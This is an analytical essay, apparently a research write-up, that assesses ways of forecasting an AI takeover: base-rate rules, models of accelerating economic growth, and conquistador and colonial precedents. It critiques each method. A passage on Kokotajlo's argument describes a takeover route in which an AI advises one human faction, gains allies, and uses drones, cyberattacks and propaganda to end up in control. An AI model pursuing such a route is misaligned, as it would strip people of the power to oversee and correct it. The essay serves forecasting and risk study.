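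His assumptions about spending are also out of date. In the cautious version of his computing forecast, the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million, but developers spent more than that on a single run well before 2026.

A 4.6 percent chance of AGI by 2036 now looks much too low as a forecast, although it may still be a fair starting point. How far to move from it depends on how much more likely recent progress was in a world that gets AGI by 2036 than in one that does not. If it was ten times as likely, for example, 4.6 percent becomes about 33 percent. If it was only three times as likely, 4.6 percent becomes about 13 percent. The choice between three and ten matters more than most of Davidson's inputs, and the history of technology gives little basis for choosing. Forecasters who take recent progress into account generally give much higher figures than his.

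### When did the failures begin?

All of these estimates, including Davidson's 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, are for the arrival of AGI, not for an AI takeover. To forecast a takeover from them, a forecaster still has to estimate whether AI would gain control after AGI arrives, and how long that would take.

A forecaster could skip those steps and apply the rule to takeover directly. Open Philanthropy's report mentions that the framework could in principle handle political questions, such as when the United States might cease to be the strongest power. The forecaster would have to choose a start date, then count the years without a takeover and do the same calculation. The table shows the results for three start dates. The last, 2023, is roughly when people began letting AI agents built on language models pursue goals over many steps with little supervision.

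| Start of the count | Failed years by 2026 | Next year, Laplace | Next ten years, Laplace | Next ten years, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Next ten years, N = 300 and v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 0.0003% | 0.003% | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| Dartmouth workshop, 1956 | 70 | 1.4% | 12.3% | 6.4% | 2.6% |
| First autonomous AI agents, 2023 | 3 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 3.2% |

Under Laplace's rule, the ten-year chance of a takeover is about twenty thousand times higher if the count starts in 2023 than if it starts with the first humans. This difference comes entirely from the choice of start date, since nothing about AI differs between the rows.

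A natural start date is the one that best fits Davidson's criterion, that failures before it reveal very little about what comes after. This rules out the first humans, because for nearly all of the 300,000 years since then, no AI could have taken over. It also rules out 1956, since no program of the 1950s could have seized control of much, and the same may be true of the agents of 2023. If AI capable of taking control doesn't exist yet, the number of relevant failures is zero. Laplace's rule then gives a 50 percent chance of takeover in the first year such AI exists, which only restates the forecaster's starting assumption.

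Davidson's defence of his simple model against critics fails for takeover. The model agrees with more realistic ones only after people have been trying for several decades. The relevant trials for takeover may have barely begun, which is the stage when the models disagree most.

Forecasters could weight the years, as Davidson did for ancient history, but nobody knows the right weights. They could instead count AI activity, treating each task given to an autonomous agent as a trial. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials after n failures is m/(n + m + 1). If n is large and m equals n, that is almost exactly one half, so the chance of a takeover is about 50 percent over whatever period it takes for the total number of trials to double. Doubling takes seventy years if the trials are calendar years counted from 1956, but it could take one year if the trials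 are tasks and the use of agents is growing fast enough. A forecaster who doesn't believe that an ordinary year of growth brings a 50 percent risk has to give up either Laplace's prior or the assumption that all the tasks are alike. That assumption is a poor one, because most tasks give an agent no opportunity to take control of anything.

In the last column of the table, the answers for 1956 and 2023 are nearly the same because a first-trial probability of 1/300 is so low that seventy failures hardly change it. This agreement doesn't solve the problem, because Davidson got 1/300 from inventions and mathematical conjectures, and there is no reason to expect takeovers to be as frequent as either. A figure for takeover would have to come from cases in which control changed hands, such as conquests and coups.

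A takeover may never happen, and the rules in the table don't account for this. If every trial has the same nonzero chance of success, success is certain in the long run. Davidson handles the equivalent problem for AGI by assigning some initial probability to AGI being impossible. Suppose a forecaster in 1956 had put 20 percent on AI never being able to take over, and the rest on Laplace's rule. Seventy years without a takeover would have raised that 20 percent to about 95 percent, because such a long run of failures was very unlikely under Laplace's rule. The chance of a takeover in the next ten years would then be 0.7 percent, down from 12.3. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same 20 percent rises only to about 24 percent, and the ten-year chance falls from 2.6 to 2.0 percent, so the forecaster who initially thought a takeover was easier now has the lower estimate.

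## Industrialisation and earlier accelerations of economic growth

The world economy has sped up at least twice, first after people took up farming and again after they built factories. Some forecasters use these accelerations to estimate when the next one will come, and their estimates range from the 2040s to about 2150. These estimates are for a jump in economic output, so using them to date an AI takeover also requires explaining why such a jump would put AI systems in control.

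### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divides history into a few growth modes, long periods in which output doubled at a steady pace. He used a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong and extended it back to two million years ago. Hardly any of the series comes from records of output. DeLong inferred output from population estimates, because until recently nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and so output grew about as fast as population.

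The table gives Hanson's preferred version of the model. He includes the growth of animal brains as a comparison, since it isn't economic growth.

| Mode | Doubling time | Start of dominance | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times | 8.9 |
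| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times | more than 9.2 by 2000 |

The row for industry gives a doubling time of six years, but the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. The figures differ because his formula lets an old and a new mode overlap. If the old mode alone would produce x and the new one y, total output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is bigger, and when a is close to zero, the switch takes a very long time. Hanson's fit gives a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour, but only a = 0.094 for industry, which supplied technology to farming and employed workers no longer needed on farms. On these figures, industry becomes the larger part of the economy only in 2020, with growth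 still speeding up towards its final rate.

To estimate how fast the next mode will grow, Hanson assumes that its speed-up will resemble the earlier ones. Dividing the doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a world economy that doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

For the date, he assumes that industry will last for as many of its own doublings as farming or hunting did. Farming dominated for some 6,900 years, which is 7.6 doublings of 909 years each. In the industrial mode 7.6 doublings take 48 years, and 48 years after 2020 is 2068. Hunting's 8.9 doublings give 2076. (Hanson's own figures, without the rounding, are 2067 and 2075.)

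If Hanson (2000) instead counts how much each mode multiplied world output, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, because by 2000 industry had already multiplied output by more than hunting or farming had. A simpler version of the model, which adds four exponential curves, gives dates from 1963 to 2162 and doubling times from eighteen days to four years. In the December 2000 revision, he claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

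Hanson had already published two very different forecasts in June 1998. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1 June 1998), he reasoned from the supply of and demand for investment capital and put the change about 150 years away. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), published four days later, he reasoned from growth modes and put it perhaps 50 years away.

Hanson also tested his method by fitting his models only to data up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the next century. The simpler model predicted that output would grow 35-fold, close to the actual 37-fold. The preferred model predicted 22-fold growth because it put the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the method is more reliable for speeds than for dates.

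A forecaster could use the same cases more cautiously, to estimate a hazard rate per doubling of output. The hunting and farming modes ended after 8.9 and 7.6 doublings, and the industrial mode has lasted about ten so far. That makes two endings in roughly 26 doublings, or a hazard of 7 or 8 percent per doubling. If the economy keeps doubling about every twenty years, the chance of a new mode is about a quarter by 2100 and reaches one half only around 2200. Because this estimate rests on just two endings, the true hazard could easily be half or double that figure.

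### Roodman's single curve

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fits a single curve, rather than separate modes, to gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) from 10,000 BC to 2019. The series starts at $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, based on four million people at $400 each, and ends at $73.6 trillion.

If Y is gross world product, his equation without its random component is

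growth rate = s × Y^B.

If B is zero, output grows exponentially at a constant rate, but if B is positive, the growth rate rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half.

He thinks this happens because technology consists of ideas, which everyone can use at once. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. It then has twice the labour, capital and skills, and uses them twice as productively, so it produces four units of output. This funds four times as much investment as before, which adds four units to each input and brings each to six. Because technology and the other inputs have all tripled, output rises ninefold, to 36.

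If B is positive, output becomes infinite at a definite date. In the equation, Y^(−B) falls in a straight line over time, and Y is infinite when it reaches zero. An economy growing at a rate g today would reach that point in 1/(B × g) years. With B at 0.5 and growth of 1 percent a year, that is 200 years, the same figure that AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives from a similar fit.

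Roodman then adds random shocks, to allow for plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and simulates thousands of alternative histories. The median year of explosion is 1527 in simulations that start from 10,000 BC. For those that start from 2019, it is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years on either side. This narrow range accounts for random shocks and imprecise fitting, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Davidson notes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* that the model gives even odds of annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2043.

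For each date, Roodman fitted his growth model to the earlier data and checked where actual world output fell in the range the model predicted. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, which suggests that the industrial revolution was too abrupt for the model's curve. The four figures since 1990 all fall low in the predicted range.

The recent error matters more for the date. For output to reach infinity in 2047, it should have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019. It had doubled since 2000, which is less than 4 percent a year. If we use the actual growth rate and ignore the random shocks, the formula predicts infinite output in about 2070. With a growth rate of 3 percent, it predicts about 2080. Hanson's preferred model also overestimated recent growth. On his figures, the world economy should have been doubling every twelve or thirteen years by 2020, but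 the last doubling took nineteen.

Roodman thinks the infinity shows that the model stops working at some point before output becomes infinite, though possibly not before it has become enormous. When he adds natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turns into a collapse. He also recalls that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

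### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the ancient figures are too poor to support any of this. As far as he can tell, the economist Michael Kremer's widely used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He adds that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15 percent. DeLong (2026), in *WEEK 2*, part of a graduate course, likewise describes his long-run series as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

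When Garfinkel fitted an equation like Roodman's to population before 1700, the exponent ranged from −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth, and its upper end is close to Roodman's estimate for output. It is therefore hard to distinguish steady exponential growth from the accelerating growth Roodman estimated using data from before 1700, even if the figures are accurate.

His preferred alternative is a one-off change around the industrial revolution. He points out that growth had different causes in different periods. Among hunter-gatherers it may have depended mostly on human evolution. Farmers cleared land, spread new crops and accumulated draft animals, while industrial societies have fossil fuels and organised research. If growth worked differently in each period, there is no common process to extrapolate, and the sample is two transitions with little in common.

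In his replies to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the criticism of the data but didn't think it favoured steady growth. On the standard figures, population grew about fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. At that rate, it would have multiplied by 13,000 over the previous ten thousand years, which is far too much, so growth must have sped up. But he conceded that this argument depends on a shaky figure. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite plausible, and most of the evidence for an acceleration before 1500 disappears.

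Christiano's other point still holds. Growth has clearly sped up since 1500, the period with better data, and a model with separate modes needs more adjustable numbers than a single curve to describe the same history. He summed up the historical evidence on whether growth will accelerate again as "maybe, maybe not", but he considers even that a big change from assuming that the future will look like the recent past.

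Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to output, which means a B of 1. Any B above zero leads to an explosion, but at a different date. He granted that accelerations may come in episodes, and that the episodes may all be in the past. But he didn't find episodes reassuring in themselves, because if Hanson's next growth mode doubles the economy every two weeks, the one after that might arrive within days.

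Garfinkel seems right about the ancient data, and losing those data weakens forecasts of precise dates most. Roodman's date of 2047 depends on a reliable exponent. The claim that growth has sped up before and might do so again requires much less of the data, but is also much less informative. Holden Karnofsky makes this weaker claim in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. Nobody disputes that growth has been far faster since industrialisation than before. He adds that if a new growth mode explains this, one still has to ask whether another could follow.

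### When English growth began

Historians used to date the industrial revolution to about 1760. *When Did Growth Begin?* (2025), by the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, dates the start of English productivity growth to about 1600. Wages alone are a misleading measure of productivity, since they rose after the Black Death only because workers were scarce. The paper therefore estimates how far wages normally fall as population rises, and attributes only the remaining changes in wages to productivity. It finds no productivity growth from 1250 to 1600, growth of about 2 percent a decade from then until 1800, and about 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860.

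Three and a half centuries without progress, followed by a fairly sudden start, doesn't look like the gradual acceleration that the single curve implies. But England was a small country, and ideas could have been accumulating elsewhere.

Hanson's extrapolation is weakened more, because one big acceleration becomes two smaller ones. His simpler model already contains a similar split, with a doubling time of 58 years from 1730 and 15 years from 1903. These two steps speed up growth by factors of about 15 and 4, rather than 145. If the next step is of similar size, the economy will double every one to four years. That would still be extraordinary, but his forecast of a two-week doubling time depends on treating all the acceleration since 1600 as a single step.

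A participant in a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* pointed out that world population grew 0.41 percent a year between 1700 and 1820, more than twice the rate of the preceding period, and concluded that growth was taking off generally by 1700. Most of the world had no factories by then. Garfinkel suspects that much of the increase came from the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once.

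### Why AI might restart the acceleration

Someone who distrusts the ancient figures might still expect explosive growth because of the economics of AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, estimates the probability that world output will grow by more than 30 percent a year at some time before 2100. At that rate, output would double in under three years.

One objection is that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant pace for 150 years. Davidson attributes this to a broken feedback loop. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas raised output. From the late nineteenth century, families had fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer led to more people. AI that could replace human workers, including researchers, would restore the loop, because companies could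 spend extra output on more AI.

In a report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson concludes that explosive growth is plausible but far from certain. He also argues that growth has increased greatly over history, and that if nobody can be sure why, nobody should be very confident that it won't increase again.

*The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the explosion a trivial consequence of the models' assumptions. Suppose output depends on the stock of machines, including AI, raised to some power α. If α is below 1, each addition to the stock yields less than the last and growth eventually slows, but if α is above 1, each addition yields more and output accelerates towards infinity. The need for human workers normally keeps α below 1, and fully automating labour removes that limit.

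The result depends on α, but values above 1 cover a whole range, and a model can easily reach them once extra output also funds better technology. A stronger objection to Davidson is that another input, such as energy, minerals or places to build, may stay scarce when labour doesn't, and hold α down instead. His mechanism would then produce a burst of growth that ends when that input runs short.

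In RAND's growth model for 2025 to 2045, the economy could grow 3.8 percentage points faster per year if people embrace AI agents. A rich country that normally grows by 2 percent a year would then grow by nearly 6 percent, which would greatly change living standards but is still far below 30 percent. On the podcast Epoch After Hours, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell complains that the debate has been anchored on one growth model, by the economist Charles Jones. Forecasts built on the same model can agree without independently confirming each other.

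### From output to control

Industrialisation changed which states held power. According to the historian Paul Bairoch's rough estimates, China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 and Britain about 2 percent. By 1880 Britain made 23 percent, and by 1900 China made 6 percent. In the Opium War of 1839–42, a British force with steam-powered gunboats defeated China and took Hong Kong. An American squadron that included steamships pushed Japan into opening its ports in 1854. Prussia moved its armies by rail and beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1871. Japan, which industrialised after 1868, defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

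Total output would have been a poor guide to these results. China probably still had the world's largest economy when it lost in 1842. The American economy outgrew Britain's in the 1870s, but Britain remained the leading naval and financial power until the First World War, about forty years later. The length of the delay before China's defeat also depends on the starting date. It was about thirty years from 1810, when English growth accelerated, or more than two centuries from 1600, when that growth began.

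The power that shifted during industrialisation passed from some humans to others. World output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019, on Roodman's figures, and humans still ran the economy in 2019. Machines such as the steam engine couldn't have governed, so the lack of a machine takeover during this acceleration is weak evidence about whether AI will take over.

Output might also double every year without a takeover if AI systems did nearly all the work but people could still replace them, overrule them and decide what they produced. None of the growth models contains a variable for whether people could keep that authority.

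An AI takeover could also come before an explosion in economic growth. Economists and forecasters like to use output as a marker because anyone can check it. Christiano, as AI Impacts reports, defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow ten times faster. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo (2020) calculates that Roodman's median of 2047 implies transformative AI by 2037, but he advises against using the figure and expects that Roodman would too.

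A takeover might even come before growth accelerates, as in Kokotajlo's example of an expensive AI adviser. Colonial history gives him some support, because some conquerors gained control before their own output jumped. Spain conquered the Aztec empire in 1521, before any known acceleration in European growth. The East India Company won the revenues of Bengal in 1765, when English productivity was still growing by only about 2 percent a decade.

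In the forum discussion of his essay, Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better metric than world output, since growth should accelerate there first. He thought most of his argument still applied. Regulation could also keep AI progress from showing up in output. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* discusses the possibility that governments will keep AI from transforming fields such as housing and medicine. Very capable systems could then exist for years without making most people richer.

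Hanson's work suggests that it is better to watch fast-growing sectors than total output. From about 1750 the number of scientific journals doubled every fifteen years, while the world economy took about a century to double. Anyone watching only total output would have missed this growth in science, which later became important. In Christiano's similar example for AI, an automated sector doubles every year or two. By the time it makes up a tenth of the economy, it adds about 5 percentage points to annual growth, and a year or two later it adds 10. An observer who waits for world output to double in four years would notice this late, and would still have to find out who was directing the sector.

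## Conquest and colonisation

The conquests of the early sixteenth century barely show up in any series of economic output, but they put millions of people under new rulers within a few years. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* that they are evidence about AI. His three cases are Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean. He warns that he is not a historian, and his original summaries came from Wikipedia.

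### A small force against an empire

Kokotajlo was answering a view he had heard from several people who work on AI, including Paul Christiano. On this view, a new AI system would start in a laboratory with almost no money or equipment, and it would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world. It would therefore have to belong to a superpower, grow much faster than the rest of the world, or have technology that nobody could defend against. In one version of the argument, China is far more capable than any single human and still can't take over the world, so an AGI would have to be vastly more capable than a human to do it.

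In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, Kokotajlo describes conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror has to get people to obey him, which he does by defeating rival rulers and by looking like the one everybody else is about to obey. He doesn't have to defeat all his rivals at once, because each victory brings him allies for the next battle.

In this model, an army's starting size matters less than whether it gains more fighters than it loses with each victory. For example, an army of 500 grows to about 100,000 after thirteen victories if each one enlarges it by half, but never reaches that size if each one shrinks it even slightly.

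Kokotajlo infers that a small force can conquer a large region with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, technology and cunning only somewhat better than its opponents', and very little prior knowledge of the place, even while its leaders are fighting each other. An AI system might therefore need no new weapons, only better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. It might advise one human faction in a war against another and end up in effective control of the winning side. Rival AI systems might take over even while competing with each other. He concludes only that takeover by a small AI in mildly favourable circumstances is less implausible than people sometimes think.

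Kokotajlo includes cunning as a factor because he doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. The Spaniards had already fought their way through the Canary Islands and the Caribbean, and Pizarro had Cortés's example to copy, while the Incas apparently knew nothing of the conquest of Mexico. Kokotajlo later contrasted the Incas with the Japanese government, which Dutch traders had warned about the American squadron that arrived in 1853. Japan then modernised without being conquered, although he thinks its greater unity may have mattered more than the warning.

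Some military historians think the weapons mattered much more than Kokotajlo allows. The Aztecs and Incas had no iron weapons and had never faced cavalry, and these historians think steel, horses or disciplined infantry might each have been enough to beat them. Kokotajlo replies that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' padded cotton, and that the Spaniards came close to annihilation several times. If the historians are right, the American cases don't support his second lesson, because they show only the less surprising result that a few hundred people with a very large advantage can win.

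### One year or forty

The figures in the table are approximate, and estimates of the Aztec and Inca populations vary by a factor of two or more. "Effective control" is the year the invaders permanently took the capital or port, and "consolidation" is the end of the last serious challenge to their rule.

| Case | Initial force | Opponent | Arrival | Effective control | Consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
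| Cortés | about 500 soldiers | Aztec empire, about 5 million people | 1519 | 1521 | 1542 |
| Pizarro | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, about 10 million people | 1532 | 1533 | 1572 |
| Albuquerque | about 500 men in 1507, 1,000 to 1,700 later | several port states; Malacca reportedly had 20,000 soldiers | sailed from Lisbon in 1506 | Goa 1510, Malacca 1511, Hormuz 1515 | never, for the ocean's trade as a whole |

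Kokotajlo's troop numbers agree well with historians' accounts, but some of his other details don't. Tlaxcala, the city-state that became Cortés's main ally, was independent and had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, whereas Kokotajlo describes it as thinking about rebelling against them. Pizarro's men had only a few guns and killed most of the Inca emperor's retinue with swords and lances, not with a volley of gunfire as he writes.

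The error about Albuquerque matters most for dating. Portugal planned to seize the ports that controlled the Indian Ocean and shut everyone else out of its trade. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed this plan by 1513, but Albuquerque failed that year to take Aden, the port he needed to close the Red Sea. By mid-century, spices were again reaching Venice through the Red Sea in roughly the old quantities. In the talk, Kokotajlo also credits the campaign with defeating the Ottomans in several naval battles. But Albuquerque's predecessor won Portugal's decisive naval victory, at Diu in 1509, against a fleet mainly from Egypt and Gujarat.

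Peru shows how much a conquest's duration depends on the chosen end point. Pizarro seized the emperor Atahualpa at Cajamarca on 16 November 1532 and entered the capital, Cuzco, almost exactly a year later. A forecaster who treats the entry into Cuzco as the end would conclude that the conquest took about a year.

But in 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and besieged Cuzco for ten months. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. The Spaniards were soon fighting each other as well, and one faction murdered Pizarro in 1541. Manco and his successors held out in the mountains of Vilcabamba until 1572, so by that measure the conquest took forty years. The point of no return probably came when the siege failed in 1537, because no Inca army had a realistic chance of expelling the Spaniards after that. Counting from Pizarro's first visit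 to an Inca town, in 1528, adds about four years to each of these figures.

An early end point for the conquest of Mexico can be wrong. Kokotajlo writes that after Cortés reached the capital, Tenochtitlan, he took the emperor Moctezuma hostage and ruled the city through him. That would date effective control to late 1519, about seven months after the landing. But the inhabitants drove the Spaniards out in the summer of 1520, inflicting heavy losses, and the Spaniards needed another year to return and take the city. The historian Matthew Restall doubts that Cortés controlled Moctezuma at all during most of those early months.

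The end of the conquest of Mexico is just as hard to date. The table ends it with the Mixtón War, an uprising in western Mexico that the viceroy put down in 1542. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk noted that the last native rebellion against European control in Mexico ended in 1933, but by then the country had been independent of Spain for more than a century.

### Smallpox and civil war

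The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that disease was the main cause of the conquests. An epidemic, probably smallpox, had spread through the Inca empire ahead of the Spaniards and killed the emperor and his chosen heir. Two of the emperor's other sons then fought a civil war, which one of them, Atahualpa, had only just won when Pizarro arrived. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor along with a large part of the capital's population. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. The lesson he drew about AI was to study whether it could create pandemics.

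Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. He also argued that even if an epidemic had cut the Americans' strength by 90 percent, a small force would still have conquered a region 1,000 times its size, rather than 10,000 times. Barnett objected that losing 90 percent of the population would also destroy a state's chain of command and its harvest, leaving hardly any state to conquer.

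Kokotajlo at first conceded part of the point and added a caveat to his essay, that small forces can do this "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. He had written down predictions beforehand, including 80 percent confidence that he would end up giving Cortés more than a one in ten chance of winning without the disease. Afterwards he thought the chance was certainly above one in ten and possibly above one half. Recording predictions in advance was good practice, but his main source, William Prescott's history from the 1840s, was written long before historians paid much attention to disease.

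The order of events in Mexico supports both men to some extent. Cortés won over Tlaxcala and entered Tenochtitlan before smallpox reached Mexico, so he didn't need an epidemic to gain allies or access to the emperor. But the Aztecs expelled him before the epidemic struck their capital, and he took the city only afterwards. By then he also had far more allies and thirteen ships on the surrounding lake, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of disease.

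For Peru, Barnett's case is stronger, since the civil war that gave Pizarro his opportunity grew out of the epidemic. Albuquerque, the only one of the three without help from an epidemic, captured ports rather than empires. Kokotajlo's original caveat therefore still seems necessary. He argues that it weakens his argument only slightly, because civil wars and other upheavals are common, but an epidemic that kills the ruler, his heir and a large part of the population is much rarer than an ordinary civil war.

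### Allies

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and 80,000 to 200,000 native allies at the final siege of Tenochtitlan, so Spaniards made up at most about 1 percent of the army. One could say that the Aztecs' neighbours overthrew them with some Spanish help, and that the Spaniards then won the struggle over who would rule. A commenter on Kokotajlo's essay suggested that the exploitation was mutual, since the allies had found a new way to defeat a hated enemy.

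Kokotajlo accepts the facts and treats alliances as how small forces grow. This reasonably answers the claim that a conqueror must start out stronger than everyone else. But the reliance on alliances also limits how far the cases generalise, because an outsider can only recruit people who want to fight their rulers and expect to keep some control over their new partner. Tlaxcala had good reason to expect that, since it had tens of thousands of warriors beside a few hundred Spaniards. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their former allies too.

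The Spanish also changed much less at first than the word "conquest" suggests. Few spoke the local languages, so they governed through native lords and collected tribute through the existing system. A farmer near Tenochtitlan in 1525 might well have owed tribute to the same local lord as in 1518. The Spanish replaced the top of the hierarchy in two years, but took generations to gain direct control over ordinary decisions. A forecaster who uses the two-year figure for Mexico is measuring how long it took to replace the people at the top.

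### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo anticipated the charge that he had cherry-picked his cases. He thinks it can't be chance that three such conquerors came from the same small part of Europe at about the same time. He also says he had never heard of Albuquerque when he began the essay. He predicted from the cases of Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a similar story elsewhere, then looked for one and found it. But searching for another success couldn't have shown him how many expeditions failed.

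Asked about failures after the talk, Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Other expeditions failed against people they had hoped to conquer. In 1517 Francisco Hernández de Córdoba landed in Yucatán with about 110 men, and the Maya killed roughly half of them and fatally wounded him. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

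Hernando de Soto is the most awkward case for Kokotajlo's explanation. He had been with Pizarro at Cajamarca, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks gave the conquistadors their advantage. In 1539 he took about 600 soldiers, more than three times Pizarro's force, into what is now the south-eastern United States. He tried Pizarro's methods, including taking chiefs hostage, but died in 1542. About half of his men escaped to Mexico the following year, having gained nothing.

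Other campaigns stalled for generations. The Spaniards began their conquest of Yucatán in 1527, had to abandon it in the 1530s and did not found a lasting capital there until 1542. The last independent Maya kingdom, in what is now northern Guatemala, fell in 1697. In Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553, drove the Spaniards from most of the land south of the Biobío River after 1598, and stayed largely independent until the 1880s.

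The empires probably fell faster because they were centralised. Whoever captured the Inca emperor could give orders to millions of people, but no Maya or Mapuche leader could surrender on behalf of all the others. Today's world, with nearly two hundred governments, resembles the Maya more than the Incas in this respect.

European attackers often lost in Asia and Africa. Albuquerque failed at Calicut in 1510 and lost Goa that May before retaking it in November. Chinese fleets beat the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed an invading Portuguese army and killed the king who led it. The Omanis took Mombasa from Portugal in 1698.

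Nobody seems to have compiled a full count of such expeditions, and the success rate depends heavily on which attempts one includes. The Spaniards conquered both of the great empires of the Americas. Europeans made no comparable conquest of the largest Asian empires before the East India Company's in the eighteenth century, but they rarely attempted one. One participant in the discussion of the talk vaguely recalled that India had been conquered in 19 out of 21 attempts, but gave no source. Even an accurate count would omit would-be invaders who never tried because they thought their chances were poor.

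### Four centuries of expansion

European expansion overall was far slower than the conquest of Mexico or Peru. According to Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), Europeans controlled 84 percent of the world's land by 1914, up from about 35 percent in 1800. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a book about Portugal's overseas wars, similarly gives about a third before industrialisation. Europeans therefore took three centuries after Columbus to claim the first third of the world's land and about one more century to claim another half. Most of these empires had ended by the mid-1970s.

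Hoffman argues that a peculiar form of military competition drove innovation in Europe, according to a review excerpted on Book Marks' page for *Empires of the Weak*. European rulers fought each other almost constantly, taxed heavily to pay for it, relied on gunpowder weapons and copied each other's improvements. Over several centuries this made their weapons better and cheaper than anyone else's. On this account, Europe's advantage built up slowly, although it could decide a particular war quickly.

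Sharman (2019), in *Empires of the weak*, argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the late eighteenth century. He attributes their expansion to disease in the Americas, deference towards strong states in Asia and Africa, and command of the sea, which they gained largely because land-based powers in those regions had little interest in it. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he adds that European expeditions overseas lacked the defining features of Europe's military revolution.

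The pattern of conquest supports Sharman for the early centuries. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a favourable review of his book, notes that the Ottomans, the Mughals and the Chinese built sprawling land empires in this period. Outside the Americas, Europeans mostly held small footholds on the coast. The Portuguese may have had some military advantage in western India, but Resenha Crítica reports that it didn't allow them to take and hold large territories.

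Sharman probably understates what Europeans gained from better ships and, later, better public finance. By the 1790s, the East India Company had more revenue than any Indian state and the support of a navy that none of them could match. But Sharman and Hoffman disagree about why Europeans won, which has little bearing on how long they took. On either account, contact with a future conqueror could last for centuries before the conquest began.

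The fast conquests also involved a much smaller share of the world than the slow one. Together the Aztec and Inca empires had perhaps 15 million people, or about 3 percent of the world's population. Kokotajlo calls such regions "large parts of the world", but an AI takeover would have to cover the whole world. The only conquest to approach that scale was the European expansion, which took four centuries, involved many rival states and never reached everyone.

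### Counting from contact

These conquests refute the claim that an actor must begin with more power than everyone it wants to rule. Cortés alone is a sufficient counterexample, even if his victory was mostly due to smallpox and the Tlaxcalans. But the conquests don't show how often a small force succeeds.

The durations are more useful, provided that the forecaster states which events mark the start and end. Measured from the arrival of an invader intending to conquer, the conquest of Mexico took two years and that of Peru between one and forty, depending on the end point. Durations measured from first contact can be much longer. Vasco da Gama reached India in 1498, and no European power controlled a large Indian state until the second half of the eighteenth century. A forecaster who uses any of these durations to estimate the delay before an AI takeover has to assume that an AI system able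 to take control already exists and is trying to do so. The invaders also depended on sailing ships, horses and messengers, so there is little reason to expect an AI takeover to last the same number of years.

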